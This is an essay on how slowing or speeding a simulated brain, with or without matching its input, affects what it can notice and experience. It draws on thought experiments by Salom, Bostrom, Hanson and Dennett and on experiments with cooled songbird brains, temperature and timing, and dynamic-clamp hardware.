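The same proof covers a closed loop. If *z* is the state of a simulated body and its surroundings, changes in both *x* and *z* depend on *x* and *z*. The pair can then be treated as one large state with no outside input, and the proof holds as long as *r* multiplies the changes in both. Another commenter on Myers's post granted that live conversation with people outside such a loop would be impractical, and suggested that fast and slow minds could exchange text, audio and video files instead.

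### Why the simulated brain can't tell

A brain's state includes its memories and whatever leads it to say something. If a reading *m* depends only on the state, then *m*(*y*(*w*)) = *m*(*x*(*rw*)), and the slowed run gives the same reading at the corresponding moment. The listener at a tenth of biological speed could count its simulated heartbeats during the ten-second sentence, check a simulated wristwatch, and then say how long the sentence seemed. The count, the watch reading and the answer would all match those from a full-speed run. For the listener to report that things felt sluggish, its simulated neurons would have to behave differently from those in the full-speed run, and they don't.

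*Simulating Space and Time* (Whitworth, 2010) illustrates this with Life, a program in which cells on a grid live or die by simple rules. If a game takes twenty minutes on one computer and two seconds on another, a creature inside it would count the same number of events in both runs and conclude that the same amount of time had passed.

Wilson, Dickey and colleagues (2022), in *A Relative Church-Turing-Deutsch Thesis from Special Relativity and Undecidability*, turn the idea into a theorem. They describe a host computer that simulates a second, local machine. The host's clock counts every host step, while the local clock advances only when the host has computed the local machine's next state and copied it into place. If the host finishes one update at step 1 and the next at step 10, its clock advances by nine between them and the local clock advances by one. Wilson and colleagues prove that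 the local machine can't compute how many host steps passed between updates unless the host supplies the number, because the local machine can't read or write anything between updates.

Their proof establishes that nothing inside the simulation varies with the host's speed, so a correct answer could only come from luck or prior knowledge. But they go too far in calling the problem undecidable "in the same sense as the Halting problem", the question of whether a given program will ever stop. A local machine that always prints "nine" would be right whenever the host happened to take nine steps. Somebody who had read about the computer before having their brain scanned might make an excellent guess at *r*, but they would make the same guess if the operator then doubled the speed.

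A simulated brain slowed together with its input can remain unaware of the slowdown only if the input doesn't reveal the outside time. A date on a screen would reveal the slowdown. So would a program that skipped spikes to meet a deadline, if the brain could notice the effects.

All of this concerns the simulated brain's states, so a conclusion about experience needs a further premise, such as functionalism. The brain's inability to notice the slowing doesn't supply that premise, because it would report that everything seemed normal even if it had no experience at all.

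### Salom's pause button

Salom nevertheless states a result about consciousness itself, as a lemma, or intermediate step, in a longer argument: "The computer running a closed simulation that contains conscious agents can be arbitrarily slow." He starts by assuming that classical physics can explain consciousness, and concludes that a brain would then have no more power to produce experience than writing out a certain long number would. He takes this as a reason to reject the assumption.

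His argument for it begins with androids living in a virtual world. Somebody presses "pause", waits ten seconds and presses "resume", and the androids carry on without noticing a gap. They also wouldn't notice if the computer slowed down a little, or even if it took a thousand years to compute one second of their world (an *r* of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹), because they can time events only against other events in the simulation.

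The lemma is correct about what the androids could notice, as the scaling argument shows. The simulation doesn't even need to be closed, since one with matched input from outside would do as well. But Salom also claims in the lemma that the agents are conscious, and for that he relies on his earlier theorem that two agents must have the same level of experience if they react to stimuli, report their inner states and reflect on their experience in effectively the same way.

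Applying that theorem to a slow computer takes some care. When Salom argues that a computer-controlled android could be conscious, he concedes that, strictly speaking, the calculations have to run in real time. An android in an ordinary room that cries out an hour after a door slams on its finger isn't reacting as a person would. He avoids this problem by moving the androids into the virtual world before slowing the computer. The door then slows down with the android, so the cry still follows the slam after the usual fraction of a simulated second.

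So the slowed android behaves normally when timed by the simulated clock, but very abnormally when timed by the clock on the wall. Salom uses the simulated clock. He imagines watching the androids on a display that might show one frame every thousand years, and says this doesn't weaken the argument. For a functionalist it doesn't, but someone who thinks consciousness depends on physical timing will ask why the simulated clock is the right one, and the lemma doesn't justify that choice.

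The ability to pause a simulation might supply an argument that slowing it doesn't affect experience. A computer that can run at *r* = 1 computes each 0.1-millisecond step in 0.1 milliseconds. If it waits 0.9 milliseconds after every step, *r* falls to 0.1. The computer still computes each step at full speed, but it pauses briefly 10,000 times per simulated second. If pauses never affect experience, then slowing the simulation this way can't affect experience either.

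The premise of Salom's lemma is open to dispute. One brief pause might be harmless even if 10,000 would be ruinous, just as a film survives the loss of one frame. And a person who believes that experience needs continuous physical activity won't accept even the ten-second pause. They can say that the experience ended when somebody pressed the button, and that a new one began afterwards with memories of the first. The android's failure to notice the pause doesn't count against this view, because its memories would be the same either way. Salom reasons well from a premise that many functionalists would accept, but his lemma gives their opponents no new reason to accept it.

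### The comparison with time dilation

Relativity seems to provide a real example of a slowed mind. A brain on a spaceship travelling at 99.5% of the speed of light runs at a tenth of its normal speed as measured by clocks on Earth, and nobody thinks the traveller loses consciousness.

This comparison came up in a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum. Vasco had argued against computational functionalism on the grounds that it would allow somebody to produce a moment of experience by doing calculations with pen and paper over a thousand years. A commenter, Toby, saw nothing strange in a moment taking that long. He wrote that if all the processes in a brain are slowed down, its moments of experience will take longer in physical time, as would happen on a fast enough spaceship.

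Vasco replied that the traveller ages normally in the spaceship's frame of reference. He argued that functionalism implies a computation can be conscious however slowly it runs in its own frame, so a fair comparison would need a brain that runs slowly as measured by a clock beside it. The closest example he could think of was a cryopreserved brain, which he doubted is conscious. Toby answered that Earth's frame is just as valid as the ship's, and that in Earth's frame the electrical and chemical processes in the traveller's brain are slower.

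Toby's physics is right, but his analogy doesn't support his conclusion. On the spaceship, the traveller's brain, watch and every other local clock slow by the same factor, a little like the philosopher Daniel Dennett's imagined universe in which everything runs a hundred times slower. An ordinary clock beside a slow computer, however, still runs at its normal rate. Observers in every frame will also agree on what a watch carried with the brain reads at the start and end of a thought, even though they measure different durations for the thought on their own clocks.

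Suppose a theory required some pattern of brain activity to be complete within 100 milliseconds, measured by a clock next to the brain. The traveller's brain would meet that requirement at any speed below that of light. A simulation at *r* = 0.1 would take a full second by the clock next to it, and would fail. Time dilation therefore refutes the idea that a mind stops being conscious because it is slow by another observer's clock, but not a theory that sets a local deadline.

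Vasco's example also has a weakness. A cryopreserved brain has stopped, so it is more like a paused simulation than a slow one. Cooling the brain before it stops doesn't multiply every rate by the same *r* either, because temperature affects some processes in a cell much more than others. The cooling brain would go through different states from a warm one, so what happened to its experience would tell us little about a slow simulation that goes through the same states as a full-speed one.

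Wilson and colleagues go further than Toby and call the effects in their model "equivalent" to those of relativity. They define a time-dilation factor as the number of host steps per local step, but note that this factor depends on what the host is computing, whereas in relativity it depends on the relative speed of two observers. Another difference is that in relativity, two travellers passing each other at constant speed each measure the other's clock as slow. A simulated brain at *r* = 0.1 with a view of the computer room would see the wall clock running ten times too fast, and the people in the room would agree that the simulation was the slow one.

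In both cases, the slowing can be discovered only by comparison with something outside the slowed system. Whitworth describes the standard thought experiment in which one twin flies off in a rocket and returns a year older to find his brother aged eighty. Neither twin felt time pass at an odd rate, and they learned of the difference only when they met again. A slowed brain whose input is slowed to match is in the travelling twin's position, and would learn its speed once someone told it the date.

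## Slowing only the brain or only the input

When a simulated brain slows down and its sensory stream doesn't, its states stop matching those of the original. The slowed equation contained *u*(*rw*), the stream delivered at the brain's own speed. With a separate input speed *s*, that term becomes *u*(*sw*). Simulated time is *t* = *rw*, so in simulated time the equation reads

d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*, *u*(*st*/*r*)).

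The two speeds now appear only as the ratio *s*/*r*. A brain at *r* = 0.1 watching a live camera therefore goes through the same states as a full-speed brain watching a recording played at ten times normal speed. A brain at *r* = 10 watching a live camera is equivalent to a full-speed brain watching a recording slowed tenfold. This makes a mismatch easy to study even though nobody has a human emulation, because researchers can change the speed of a recording and play it to a person.

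### From one neuron to a sentence

The neuron in the two-input example fires when its voltage reaches 1.9. With matched input, the voltage peaked at 1.78 at every speed, so the neuron did not fire. At *r* = 0.1, its time constant lasts 200 wall-clock milliseconds, but live inputs still arrive 5 wall-clock milliseconds apart, or 0.5 simulated milliseconds. The first input has decayed only to e^(−5/200), or about 0.975, when the second arrives. The voltage therefore peaks at about 1.98, and the neuron fires when it should not.

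This particular neuron starts to fire when it shouldn't if *r* drops below about 0.42. If the brain runs too fast, the neuron can fail to fire when it should. For example, two inputs 1 millisecond apart should raise its voltage to a peak of 1.95 and make it fire. At *r* = 10 with live input, they arrive 10 simulated milliseconds apart, the voltage reaches only 1.61, and the neuron doesn't fire.

The table shows the same arithmetic for a lamp that flashes ten times per second and a speaker who produces four syllables per second, with all input live.

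| *r* | Gap between inputs (simulated ms) | Peak voltage | Neuron | Flashes per simulated second | Syllables per simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 1.08 | Silent | 1 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 5 | 1.78 | Silent | 10 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.88 | Silent | 20 | 8 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.94 | Fires | 40 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.98 | Fires | 100 | 40 |

When a light flashes fast enough, people see it as steady. Haarlem, O'Connell and colleagues (2024), in *The speed of sight*, measured this limit in 88 adults aged 18 to 35. In a test that presented flicker rates in random order, the average limit was about 50 flashes per second, and individuals ranged from 34 to 61. All of them would easily see the flicker of a lamp flashing ten times per second. For a simulated brain at *r* = 0.1, the same lamp flashes 100 times per simulated second and should look steady. A simulation of the average participant's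 visual system would stop seeing the flicker when *r* fell to about 0.2.

The limit depends on the brightness and size of the light, among other things, so a light flashing 100 times per second may still visibly flicker. The review *Critical Flicker Fusion Frequency* gives a human range of 50 to 90 flashes per second and mentions reports of people distinguishing flickering from steady light at up to 500.

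Speech comprehension fails at a smaller mismatch. Gransier, Peeters and Wouters (2023), in *The importance of temporal-fine structure to perceive time-compressed speech with and without*, played compressed Dutch sentences for fourteen young adults to repeat. The listeners got 99.8% of the keywords at 6.6 syllables per second, but only 41.9% at 15.6, where individual scores ranged from 12.5% to 84%. A simulated listener with the same limits could follow a live speaker talking at four syllables per second almost perfectly at *r* = 0.6, but would miss more than half the keywords at *r* = 0.26. At *r* = 0.1 it would hear forty syllables per simulated second, well over twice the rate at which the volunteers missed more than half the keywords.

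Ghitza (2014), in *Behavioral evidence for the role of cortical θ oscillations*, attributes the limit to a rhythm in the brain's hearing areas that locks on to syllables and can't exceed about nine cycles per second. He compressed spoken strings of digits by up to eight times, cut the result into short pieces and put gaps between them. His eight listeners could keep up as long as the pieces came no faster than about nine per second, with roughly one syllable's worth of speech in each. In a simulation at *r* = 0.1, the same rhythm would reach at most 0.9 cycles per wall-clock second. If Ghitza is right about the limit, a simulated listener needs an *r* of at least 0.44 to follow four live syllables per second reliably, no matter how a program spaces them.

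A simulated listener could do worse than these volunteers, because Gransier and colleagues compressed the sentences without changing the pitch of the voices. A simulated ear running at *r* = 0.1 and connected to a live microphone would also hear every pitch ten times too high. A 200-hertz voice would become a 2,000-hertz one, and any sound above 2,000 hertz would exceed the upper limit of human hearing, about 20,000 hertz. An engineer could avoid this by using a separate full-speed program to split the sound into frequencies, as the ear does, and sending only the results to the slow brain. The pitches would then be right, but the rhythm would still be ten times too fast.

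### What a mismatched brain would experience

A mismatch can change what the brain experiences, but that isn't a reason to think it experiences nothing. A person watching a film at ten times its normal speed sees a blur of movement but is as conscious as usual. An accurate emulation at *r* = 0.1 with a live camera goes through the same states as this person's brain, so a functionalist should say that it sees the blur too. Someone who rejects functionalism can still deny that it sees anything, but the blur doesn't support that denial. Their reason should apply equally to a slow brain with matched input and ordinary states.

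A mismatch could end an experience in some cases. In some people with epilepsy, a light flashing around twenty times per second can trigger a seizure and loss of consciousness. At *r* = 0.1, a live light flashing twice per second reaches the emulated brain at twenty flashes per simulated second. An emulation of such a person might have a seizure in front of a harmless indicator lamp, and a functionalist could agree that its experience had stopped. But the same would happen to the original person in front of a light flashing twenty times per second, because the pattern of brain activity causes the seizure, and that pattern would also occur at full speed.

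Two extra runs can separate the effects of mismatch from those of slowness. If a simulated listener at *r* = 0.1 gives nonsensical answers about a sentence from a live microphone, the operator can restore its starting state and play it a recording of the sentence at a tenth of normal speed. If the answers are now sensible, the slow hardware wasn't the problem. The operator can also run the listener at *r* = 1 and play the recording at ten times normal speed, which should produce the same nonsense, word for word. Neither run can show whether the listener is conscious, but they can stop an observer from treating garbled answers as evidence that slow brains aren't conscious.

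### The falling cup

The best-known example of a mismatch involves a fast brain. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine an upload, a human mind transferred to a computer, that runs a thousand times faster than the original brain and sees the world through a video camera. When somebody drops a coffee mug, the upload watches it fall slowly towards the floor while finishing the morning newspaper and sending a few emails. One second in the room is about 17 minutes for the upload, and the example leads them to a moral principle about whether the upload's time or the room's time should count.

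Their description gets the timing right. With *r* = 1,000 and *s* = 1, a mug's one-metre fall, which takes 0.45 seconds, lasts seven and a half simulated minutes. Bostrom's later version is less careful. The blog post *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes a passage from his book *Superintelligence* in which a mind running 10,000 times faster than normal watches a teacup fall for "several hours". At that speed, a one-metre fall lasts an hour and a quarter, and a three-hour fall would have to start nearly six metres up.

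What the upload would see depends on the camera. An ordinary video camera takes about 30 pictures per second, so at *r* = 1,000 a new picture arrives every 33 simulated seconds. The upload would see the mug's fall as about fourteen stills, each lasting half a minute, rather than as a slow drift. The camera would need to take tens of thousands of pictures per second to show the fall as smoothly as a film. Sound would be degraded more. If the microphone fed a simulated ear directly, a 200-hertz voice would become one slow swing of air pressure every five simulated seconds, far too slow to hear.

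The upload in the story can read the newspaper at its usual pace only if the page responds at its usual pace, so the newspaper has to be in a simulated environment with *s* = *r*. The upload therefore receives matched input from the newspaper and mismatched input from the room at the same time. Most of its life could be normal, with only its view of the room being very slow.

### Ways to keep up with the world

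A slow brain can avoid the blur if a program stores the live stream in a buffer and plays it back at the brain's own speed. The brain then has matched input, at the price of falling behind. After *W* wall-clock seconds, the stream has delivered *sW* seconds of events and the brain has read *rW* of them, which leaves

(*s* − *r*) × *W*

seconds unread. If the stream then stops, the brain needs (*s* − *r*) × *W*/*r* wall-clock seconds to finish. At *r* = 0.1, ten seconds of live speech leave nine seconds unread, and these take another 90 to play. An hour of speech leaves 54 minutes unread and another nine hours of listening.

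For a recording, this only takes extra time and storage, because the end of a recorded lecture is the same whenever the listener reaches it. In a conversation, what the speaker says next depends on what the listener has just done. Suppose a speaker asks a ten-second question and waits for an answer. A listener at *r* = 0.1 hears the end of it after 100 seconds, thinks for half a simulated second and takes three simulated seconds to reply. The reply is complete 135 seconds after the question began. A patient speaker could wait that long, and the two would in effect be exchanging voice messages. An impatient speaker would have rephrased the question and left by then, and the rephrased question would be in the buffer behind the original. The listener also can't interrupt, or nod in time to encourage the speaker to go on.

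Vision has the same difficulty whenever the brain can move its eyes. If the listener turns its head to the left, the buffer still holds the view from where the camera was pointing during recording. A stored panorama would help, but the listener still couldn't catch an object that had already rolled off the table.

A brain that runs faster than its input arrives will empty its buffer. At *r* = 10, a program can collect ten seconds of speech, play it to the brain in one wall-clock second, and pause the brain for the next nine while it collects more. The speech sounds normal, and the brain can't notice the pauses. But the brain then averages only biological speed, so the benefit of the faster hardware is lost.

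Dropping part of the stream keeps a slow brain up to date, but the effect depends on which part the program drops. If it keeps every tenth picture from a camera that takes 30 per second, the brain at *r* = 0.1 gets 30 pictures per simulated second, which look like smooth film. But the film still runs at ten times normal speed, because thinning the stream reduces the amount of data without changing *s*/*r*. Thinning can also create false motion, as when a wheel in a film seems to turn backwards. The program could instead play one second of the stream at the matched speed, skip the next nine and repeat. The people in each clip would then move and talk normally, but the brain would miss 90% of what they do, so it could notice that it's raining but couldn't follow a sentence.

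A virtual world that slows down with the brain avoids all these losses. The brain can turn its head, talk to other simulated people and catch a simulated ball. However, the designer must also compute the surroundings, and the brain loses direct contact with the physical world. A human visitor wearing a headset would see the virtual world running at a tenth of normal speed, and would experience the mismatch instead of the inhabitants.

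The economist Robin Hanson, whose book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a society of emulated people, proposes giving fast minds physical bodies scaled to their speed, so faster minds get smaller bodies. If a hand moves at the same speed in metres per second, an arm a tenth as long completes its swing in a tenth of the time. A mind at *r* = 10 would then suit a body about 17 centimetres tall, and one at *r* = 1,000 a body under two millimetres tall. A mind at *r* = 0.1 would need a body 17 metres tall.

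Smaller bodies fix only part of the mismatch, because gravity doesn't shrink with them. Fall time is proportional to the square root of height, so a cup dropped from a tenth of the usual height lands in about a third of the usual time. To a mind at *r* = 10, that fall still seems to last about three times as long as usual. Small bodies would let fast minds work and talk with each other, but people of ordinary size would seem as slow to them as before.

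### Cooling part of a brain

Biologists can slow part of a living brain by cooling it, because chemical processes in neurons run more slowly in the cold. Long and Fee (2008) did this to zebra finches in *Using temperature to analyse temporal dynamics in the songbird motor pathway*. A male zebra finch sings a fixed phrase, or motif, that lasts between half a second and a second. Long and Fee placed a small electric cooler over HVC, a forebrain region involved in song, on both sides of the brain.

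The song slowed in all ten birds, by 17% to 45%, giving the song an *r* of 0.86 to 0.69. Each degree of cooling stretched it by 2.8% on average. Details within a syllable stretched by 2.9% per degree, the intervals between the starts of syllables by 3.1%, and the intervals between motifs by 3.2%, while the silent gaps stretched a little more. The sounds themselves hardly changed, whereas playing a tape slowly also lowers its pitch. Cooling RA, the next region in the pathway, by as much as 10 °C had no detectable effect on timing after Long and Fee corrected for the cooling that spread to HVC.

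The results suggest that each neuron in HVC sets off the next, and that cooling delays each one slightly. The sequence can therefore run at different speeds in a living brain and keep its order. The speeds were partly mismatched, because the slowed HVC was sending commands to a brainstem and vocal organ at normal temperature. This works because the warm parts mostly wait for the next command.

Slowing one part of the brain slows behaviour unevenly when other parts that shape it keep running at normal speed. Andalman, Foerster and Fee (2011), in *Control of Vocal and Respiratory Patterns in Birdsong*, also cooled HVC and measured air pressure inside the birds. The out-breaths that carry the syllables stretched evenly. Most of the quick in-breaths between syllables stretched mainly towards the end, and some looked like an ordinary in-breath that the bird had cut off later than usual. Andalman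 and colleagues conclude that circuits outside HVC, which were still warm and are probably in the brainstem, help to shape the in-breath.

In canaries, a larger mismatch can break syllables apart. *Temperature Induced Syllable Breaking Unveils Nonlinearly Interacting Timescales in Birdsong Motor Pathway* reports the effects of cooling HVC in seven males. The syllables stretched as HVC cooled to 5 °C below normal, and with further cooling many of the complex ones broke into shorter pieces. *A circular model for song motor control in Serinus canaria* reproduces the breaks by treating HVC as part of a loop, in which other brain regions send signals back to it. In the model, cold lengthens the bursts in HVC and delays the returning signals but does not change the pulses that start the song, so the loop settles into a different pattern.

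These experiments support the calculation for neurons. A modest mismatch may only stretch the output, but a larger one can change the pattern altogether. The experiments don't show that uniform slowing would be harmful, because nobody slowed the whole bird. Even within the cooled region, the slowing was only roughly uniform, because cold slows some processes more than others. A bird's song is also a movement, so it doesn't directly measure what singing slowly is like for the bird.

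### Temperature and the judgement of time

Judgements of time are a little closer to experience. In *Using temperature to analyze the neural basis of a time-based decision* (2023), Monteiro, Rodrigues and colleagues trained rats to poke their noses into one of two holes to report whether the gap between two tones was longer or shorter than 1.5 seconds. They cooled or warmed the striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps select actions. In anaesthetised rats, cooling stretched the patterns of activity there and warming compressed them. In rats doing the task, cooling shifted the choices towards "short" and warming towards "long", without a matching change in the speed of the rats' movements.

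The ratio *s*/*r* predicts this result for a slow clock in a full-speed world. If the activity that tracks time runs at nine-tenths of its normal speed, only 1.35 seconds' worth of it fits into 1.5 seconds, so the interval seems shorter than it was. But Monteiro and colleagues changed the speed of only one part of the brain and measured only which of two holes the rat chose. A rat could misjudge the interval this way even if everything it saw and heard seemed to go by at the usual pace.

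In people, researchers usually change the temperature of the whole body. In *Core body temperature speeds up temporal processing and choice behavior under deadlines* (2019), van Maanen, van der Mijn and colleagues taught men a one-second interval and asked them to reproduce it with two button presses. Each man did this in a 36 °C bath on one day and a 38 °C bath on another. The 27 men analysed produced shorter intervals towards the end of the hot bath, when their core temperature had risen. This would be expected if an internal clock were reaching the learned count too soon.

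The review *Frequency matters* calls this one of the most reliable findings about human timing, and describes it as people judging intervals to be shorter when they are warm. A warmer clock runs faster in both people and rats, but the results look opposite because the tasks differ. A person asked to produce one second stops too early when their clock is fast, while a rat that hears a fixed interval counts too much time and classifies it as long.

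The hot bath also raised the men's heart rates, and van Maanen and colleagues accept that arousal may have contributed. Even if arousal played no part, a shorter button press wouldn't prove that the men's experience had sped up. Bostrom and Yudkowsky distinguish a change in the rate of the mind from a mistake about how much time has passed, and give the example of a stimulant that makes thoughts race without much changing the speed of the brain's basic operations. The bath experiment can't separate these two effects, but the operator of a slowed simulation can, by comparing the known value of *r* with the simulated person's judgements.

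### Living with a delay

Delaying input doesn't slow it down. If a video link delays everything by 200 milliseconds, events still unfold at their normal pace and *s*/*r* is still 1. Experiments with delays therefore test whether a brain can cope with a constant lag, not whether it can cope with running at the wrong speed.

People cope well with short lags. In *Effect before Cause*, Heron, Hanson and Whitaker (2009) had five observers press a mouse button and get a flash, click or tap after a fixed delay of between 50 and 800 milliseconds. When the experimenters then shortened the delay, observers often reported that the flash had come before the press, although it never did. Their sense of simultaneity had shifted enough to cancel most of a small delay. The shift grew as the delay increased to about 200 milliseconds and weakened beyond that, probably because the observers stopped treating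 the flash as something they had caused. In *Exposure to delayed visual feedback of the hand changes motor-sensory synchrony perception*, Keetels and Vroomen (2012) found a similar shift in people who watched their own tapping hand on video 40 to 120 milliseconds late.

Continuous movement is harder, and the studies disagree. *Sensorimotor Adaptation to Violations of Temporal Contiguity* reports that people can adapt to delayed vision, although earlier work found no such improvement. *Predictability is necessary for closed-loop visual feedback delay adaptation* (Rohde, van Dam and Ernst, 2014) offers an explanation. In that study, people learned to follow a moving target by hand with vision delayed by 200 milliseconds. Only those who could predict the target's path adapted so fully that their sense of simultaneity shifted. The skill may also be narrow, since de la Malla, López-Moliner and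 Brenner (2014) found that learning to handle a delay in one task didn't transfer to others.

This adaptation wouldn't help a slow brain that reads live input through a buffer. At *r* = 0.1, the brain falls another nine wall-clock seconds behind for every second of input it processes, so there is no constant lag to learn. Without a buffer, the slow brain has little trouble with delays, because a lag of 200 wall-clock milliseconds is only 20 milliseconds in simulated time.

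The experiments matter more for fast brains, since speeding up a brain magnifies every delay outside it. Suppose a camera and a robot arm together take 20 milliseconds to show the result of a command, which most people would hardly notice. At *r* = 10 the lag lasts 200 simulated milliseconds, about where the shift in Heron and colleagues' observers began to weaken. At *r* = 1,000 it lasts 20 simulated seconds. Rohde and colleagues describe a 1964 study of remote manipulation in which some people slowed down when the delay was too much for them, while others made a quick movement, waited for the picture to catch up, and then corrected the movement. The fast upload would probably have to work the same way, with long waits between movements.

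## Connecting a simulation to living tissue or a physical body

A simulation has to run at close to biological speed when something that can't be slowed depends on its output. A falling body is a simple case. Suppose a simulated brain controls a stiff robot with its mass about one metre above its ankles. If the robot starts to tip from a lean of one degree, gravity multiplies the lean by

cosh(*t* / 0.32)

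after *t* wall-clock seconds. A brain at *r* = 1 that takes 100 milliseconds to respond acts when the lean is 1.05 degrees. At *r* = 0.1, the same response takes a full second, and by then the lean is about 11 degrees, which most people could correct only by taking a step. With a simulated robot slowed to match, the brain would catch it at 1.05 degrees again.

### Deadlines, delay and jitter

Engineers classify deadlines by what happens when the output comes late. Ritchie and Klein give the usual definitions in *Computing in the nick of time*. Missing a hard deadline makes the whole system fail. A result that misses a firm deadline is useless, but the system can survive an occasional miss. A result that misses a soft deadline loses value gradually. A robot that is tipping over has a hard deadline to correct its balance. A robot catching a ball has a firm deadline, because it misses the ball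 if its hand arrives late but can try again with the next one. Conversation has soft deadlines, since a reply after five seconds is awkward and a reply after an hour may be worthless.

Whether a simulation meets a deadline depends on its delay and jitter, which the speed ratio *r* doesn't measure. Delay, or latency, is the time between when an output is due and when it arrives. Jitter is the variation in that delay.

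Suppose a program simulates a brain in batches of 100 milliseconds. It collects 100 milliseconds of camera input, takes another 100 milliseconds to compute the brain's activity over that period, and then sends all the resulting commands to a robot arm at once. The program never falls further behind, so its average *r* is 1. But the arm receives commands only once every 100 milliseconds, and they arrive late, by 200 milliseconds for a command due at the start of the batch and 100 milliseconds for one due at the end.

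A faster computer would only partly solve this. If it computed each batch in 10 milliseconds, the delays would range from 10 to 110 milliseconds. Even an infinitely fast computer would leave delays of up to 100 milliseconds, because it can't start on a batch until all its input has arrived. The program could remove the jitter by holding every command until exactly 200 milliseconds after it was due, but then every command would be as late as the slowest one is now. To reduce both delay and jitter, the programmer has to make the batches smaller.

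In *RTHybrid*, Amaducci, Reyes-Sanchez and colleagues (2019) stress that real-time performance depends on precision as well as speed, since an output can also come too early. They tested how punctually several versions of the Linux operating system could start a task 20,000 times per second on heavily loaded computers. Ordinary Linux was sometimes more than a millisecond late, because it interrupts programs to run other tasks. Three versions modified for real-time work were at most 4, 6 and 16 microseconds late, and the most punctual ran on the oldest computer.

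Another of their tests produced occasional overruns, as Ye's fly chip did. The program had 100 microseconds for each round of reading, computing and sending. One neuron model needed only 2.4 microseconds of that on average, but took up to 136 microseconds on a handful of the three million rounds. The program made up the lost time by shortening its wait in the next round. That would be good enough for a soft deadline, but not for a hard one, which allows no overruns.

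### Joining simulated neurons to living ones

Biologists have connected simulated parts to living cells for more than thirty years, mostly with a technique called the dynamic clamp. An electrode measures the voltage across a living cell's membrane. A computer calculates the current that some simulated channels in the membrane would pass at that voltage, and the electrode injects that current into the cell. The current changes the voltage, the computer reads the new voltage, and the cycle repeats. For the simplest kind of channel, the calculation is

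*I* = −*g* (*V* − *E*),

where *V* is the measured voltage, *g* is how easily the channel conducts, and *E* is the voltage at which its current would reverse.

Desai, Gray and Johnston (2017), in *A Dynamic Clamp on Every Rig*, built such a system around a small microcontroller for less than $100. They say that in the mammalian cortex the cycle must repeat much more than 10,000 times per second. Their system repeated it nearly 100,000 times per second, with a delay of about 10 microseconds and less than 2 microseconds of jitter. They tested it on an electronic stand-in for a cell and on neurons in slices of mouse brain.

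The hardest test for Desai and colleagues was the sodium current that drives a spike, because the gates that let sodium into a cell open in less than half a millisecond. A gate moves towards the position where it would settle at the present voltage, with a time constant *τ*. A simple program that updates the gate every *h* seconds multiplies the remaining gap by (1 − *h*/*τ*) each time. The gap shrinks smoothly when *h* is small, but if *h* is more than twice *τ*, each update overshoots by more than the previous gap and the error keeps growing. The team found that their simulated sodium current became unstable when updates were more than 200 microseconds apart, was stable but inaccurate between 25 and 200 microseconds, and was generally satisfactory below 25.

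The living cell's voltage keeps changing while the computer calculates, so the model's time step equals the wall-clock time between updates. A slow processor therefore makes the steps longer, which can change the result, and shortening the steps and letting the run take longer doesn't solve this.

Other experiments use similar intervals. *Unraveling the role of asymmetric excitatory and inhibitory synaptic inputs* reports updating simulated synapses on retinal cells every 25 microseconds. *Corticothalamic Synaptic Noise as a Mechanism for Selective Attention in Thalamic Neurons* reports an interval of 50 to 100 microseconds. Some laboratories accept looser timing. *Single electrode dynamic clamp with StdpC* describes software that uses time steps of varying length because it runs on Windows, which can't guarantee when a program will run.

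In *Dynamic clamping human and rabbit atrial calcium current*, researchers used a drug to block the calcium current in living heart muscle cells and replaced it with a simulated one. They calculated and injected it every 50 microseconds, so that the simulated current and the cell's voltage affected each other.

A hybrid circuit joins a whole simulated neuron to a living one. Amaducci and colleagues built such circuits with neurons from the cluster of cells that drives rhythmic movements of a crab's stomach. The software first adjusted the model neuron's speed so that its bursts lasted as long as the living neuron's. The two neurons then inhibited each other through simulated synapses and began firing bursts in turn. During these experiments, one of the real-time operating systems always stayed within a limit of 50 microseconds, while another met only a 100-microsecond limit.

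The review *Trends and Challenges in Neuroengineering* describes a larger circuit, in which Le Masson and colleagues connected model neurons to living neurons from the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses. They found that inhibitory feedback could cut the cortex off from sensory input, in a state that resembled sleep.

The timing of living cells also varies. *Slow Noise in the Period of a Biological Oscillator Underlies Gradual Trends* reports on pairs of one living and one simulated neuron, and attributes drifts and sudden jumps in their relative timing to slow changes in the living cell's rhythm. A simulated neuron running at a steady *r* of 1 can therefore still lose synchrony with the living one, so it has to respond to the cell's actual activity.

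DishBrain reverses the arrangement by connecting living neurons to a simulated world. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* describes neurons grown on a grid of electrodes that both record their activity and stimulate them. The neurons' activity affects a simplified game of Pong, and the stimulation gives them feedback about what happened. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* explains that the cells came from mouse embryos or human stem cells, and *Graph-based representation learning of neuronal dynamics and behavior* analyses 437 sessions with 24 cultures. The game designer can choose how fast the ball moves, but the game then has to respond at the neurons' pace. Learning to play in real time doesn't show that the cultures experience anything, despite the word "sentience" in the first paper's title.

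All these experiments replace or add a current, a synapse or a few cells, and nobody has replaced a brain region this way. They show that living tissue can interact with a simulated part if the part responds within tens of microseconds, and that cheap hardware is sometimes fast enough.

### Dennett on fast thinking

The experiments concern whether two systems can work together. Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, a chapter of *The Intentional Stance*, argues that speed also matters to whether something deserves to be called a mind. He was replying to the philosopher John Searle, who held that no computer could have a mind merely by running the right program. Dennett rejected this, but he thought it might be true that no digital computer could control the "swift, intelligent, intentional activity" of a normal human being, because even the right program might run too slowly.

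Dennett starts with *Flatland*, a story about intelligent creatures in a two-dimensional world. A sceptic had objected that a flat brain couldn't work because its wires would have to cross. Dennett answers that signals could take turns at the crossings, like cars at traffic lights. A flat brain could compute anything a solid one could, but more slowly, and a creature that can't work out what is happening around it in time to protect itself isn't intelligent in any practical sense.

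Dennett means speed relative to events. If everything that mattered to a creature happened a hundred times more slowly, its brain could slow down by the same factor without loss, but the creature could not cope if moved to our universe. He compares two machines that run the same program, one of them a million times slower and perhaps made of beer cans and string. Both compute the same function, but only the fast one could guide a body through the world. He says we may therefore call the fast one "literally a mind", but not the slow one. He adds that slowing down the outside world would have the same effect as speeding up the slow machine, "if that made sense".

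In a virtual environment running at its own speed, the slow twin can guide a virtual body as well as the fast machine guides a real one. By Dennett's test it would then count as a mind, but it would stop counting as one when connected to a robot, although nothing inside the machine had changed before the first signal arrived. That is acceptable if "mind" means the ability to control a body in a given place. It would be a strange conclusion about experience, but Dennett doesn't draw it, and he says in the same chapter that he is leaving consciousness for elsewhere.

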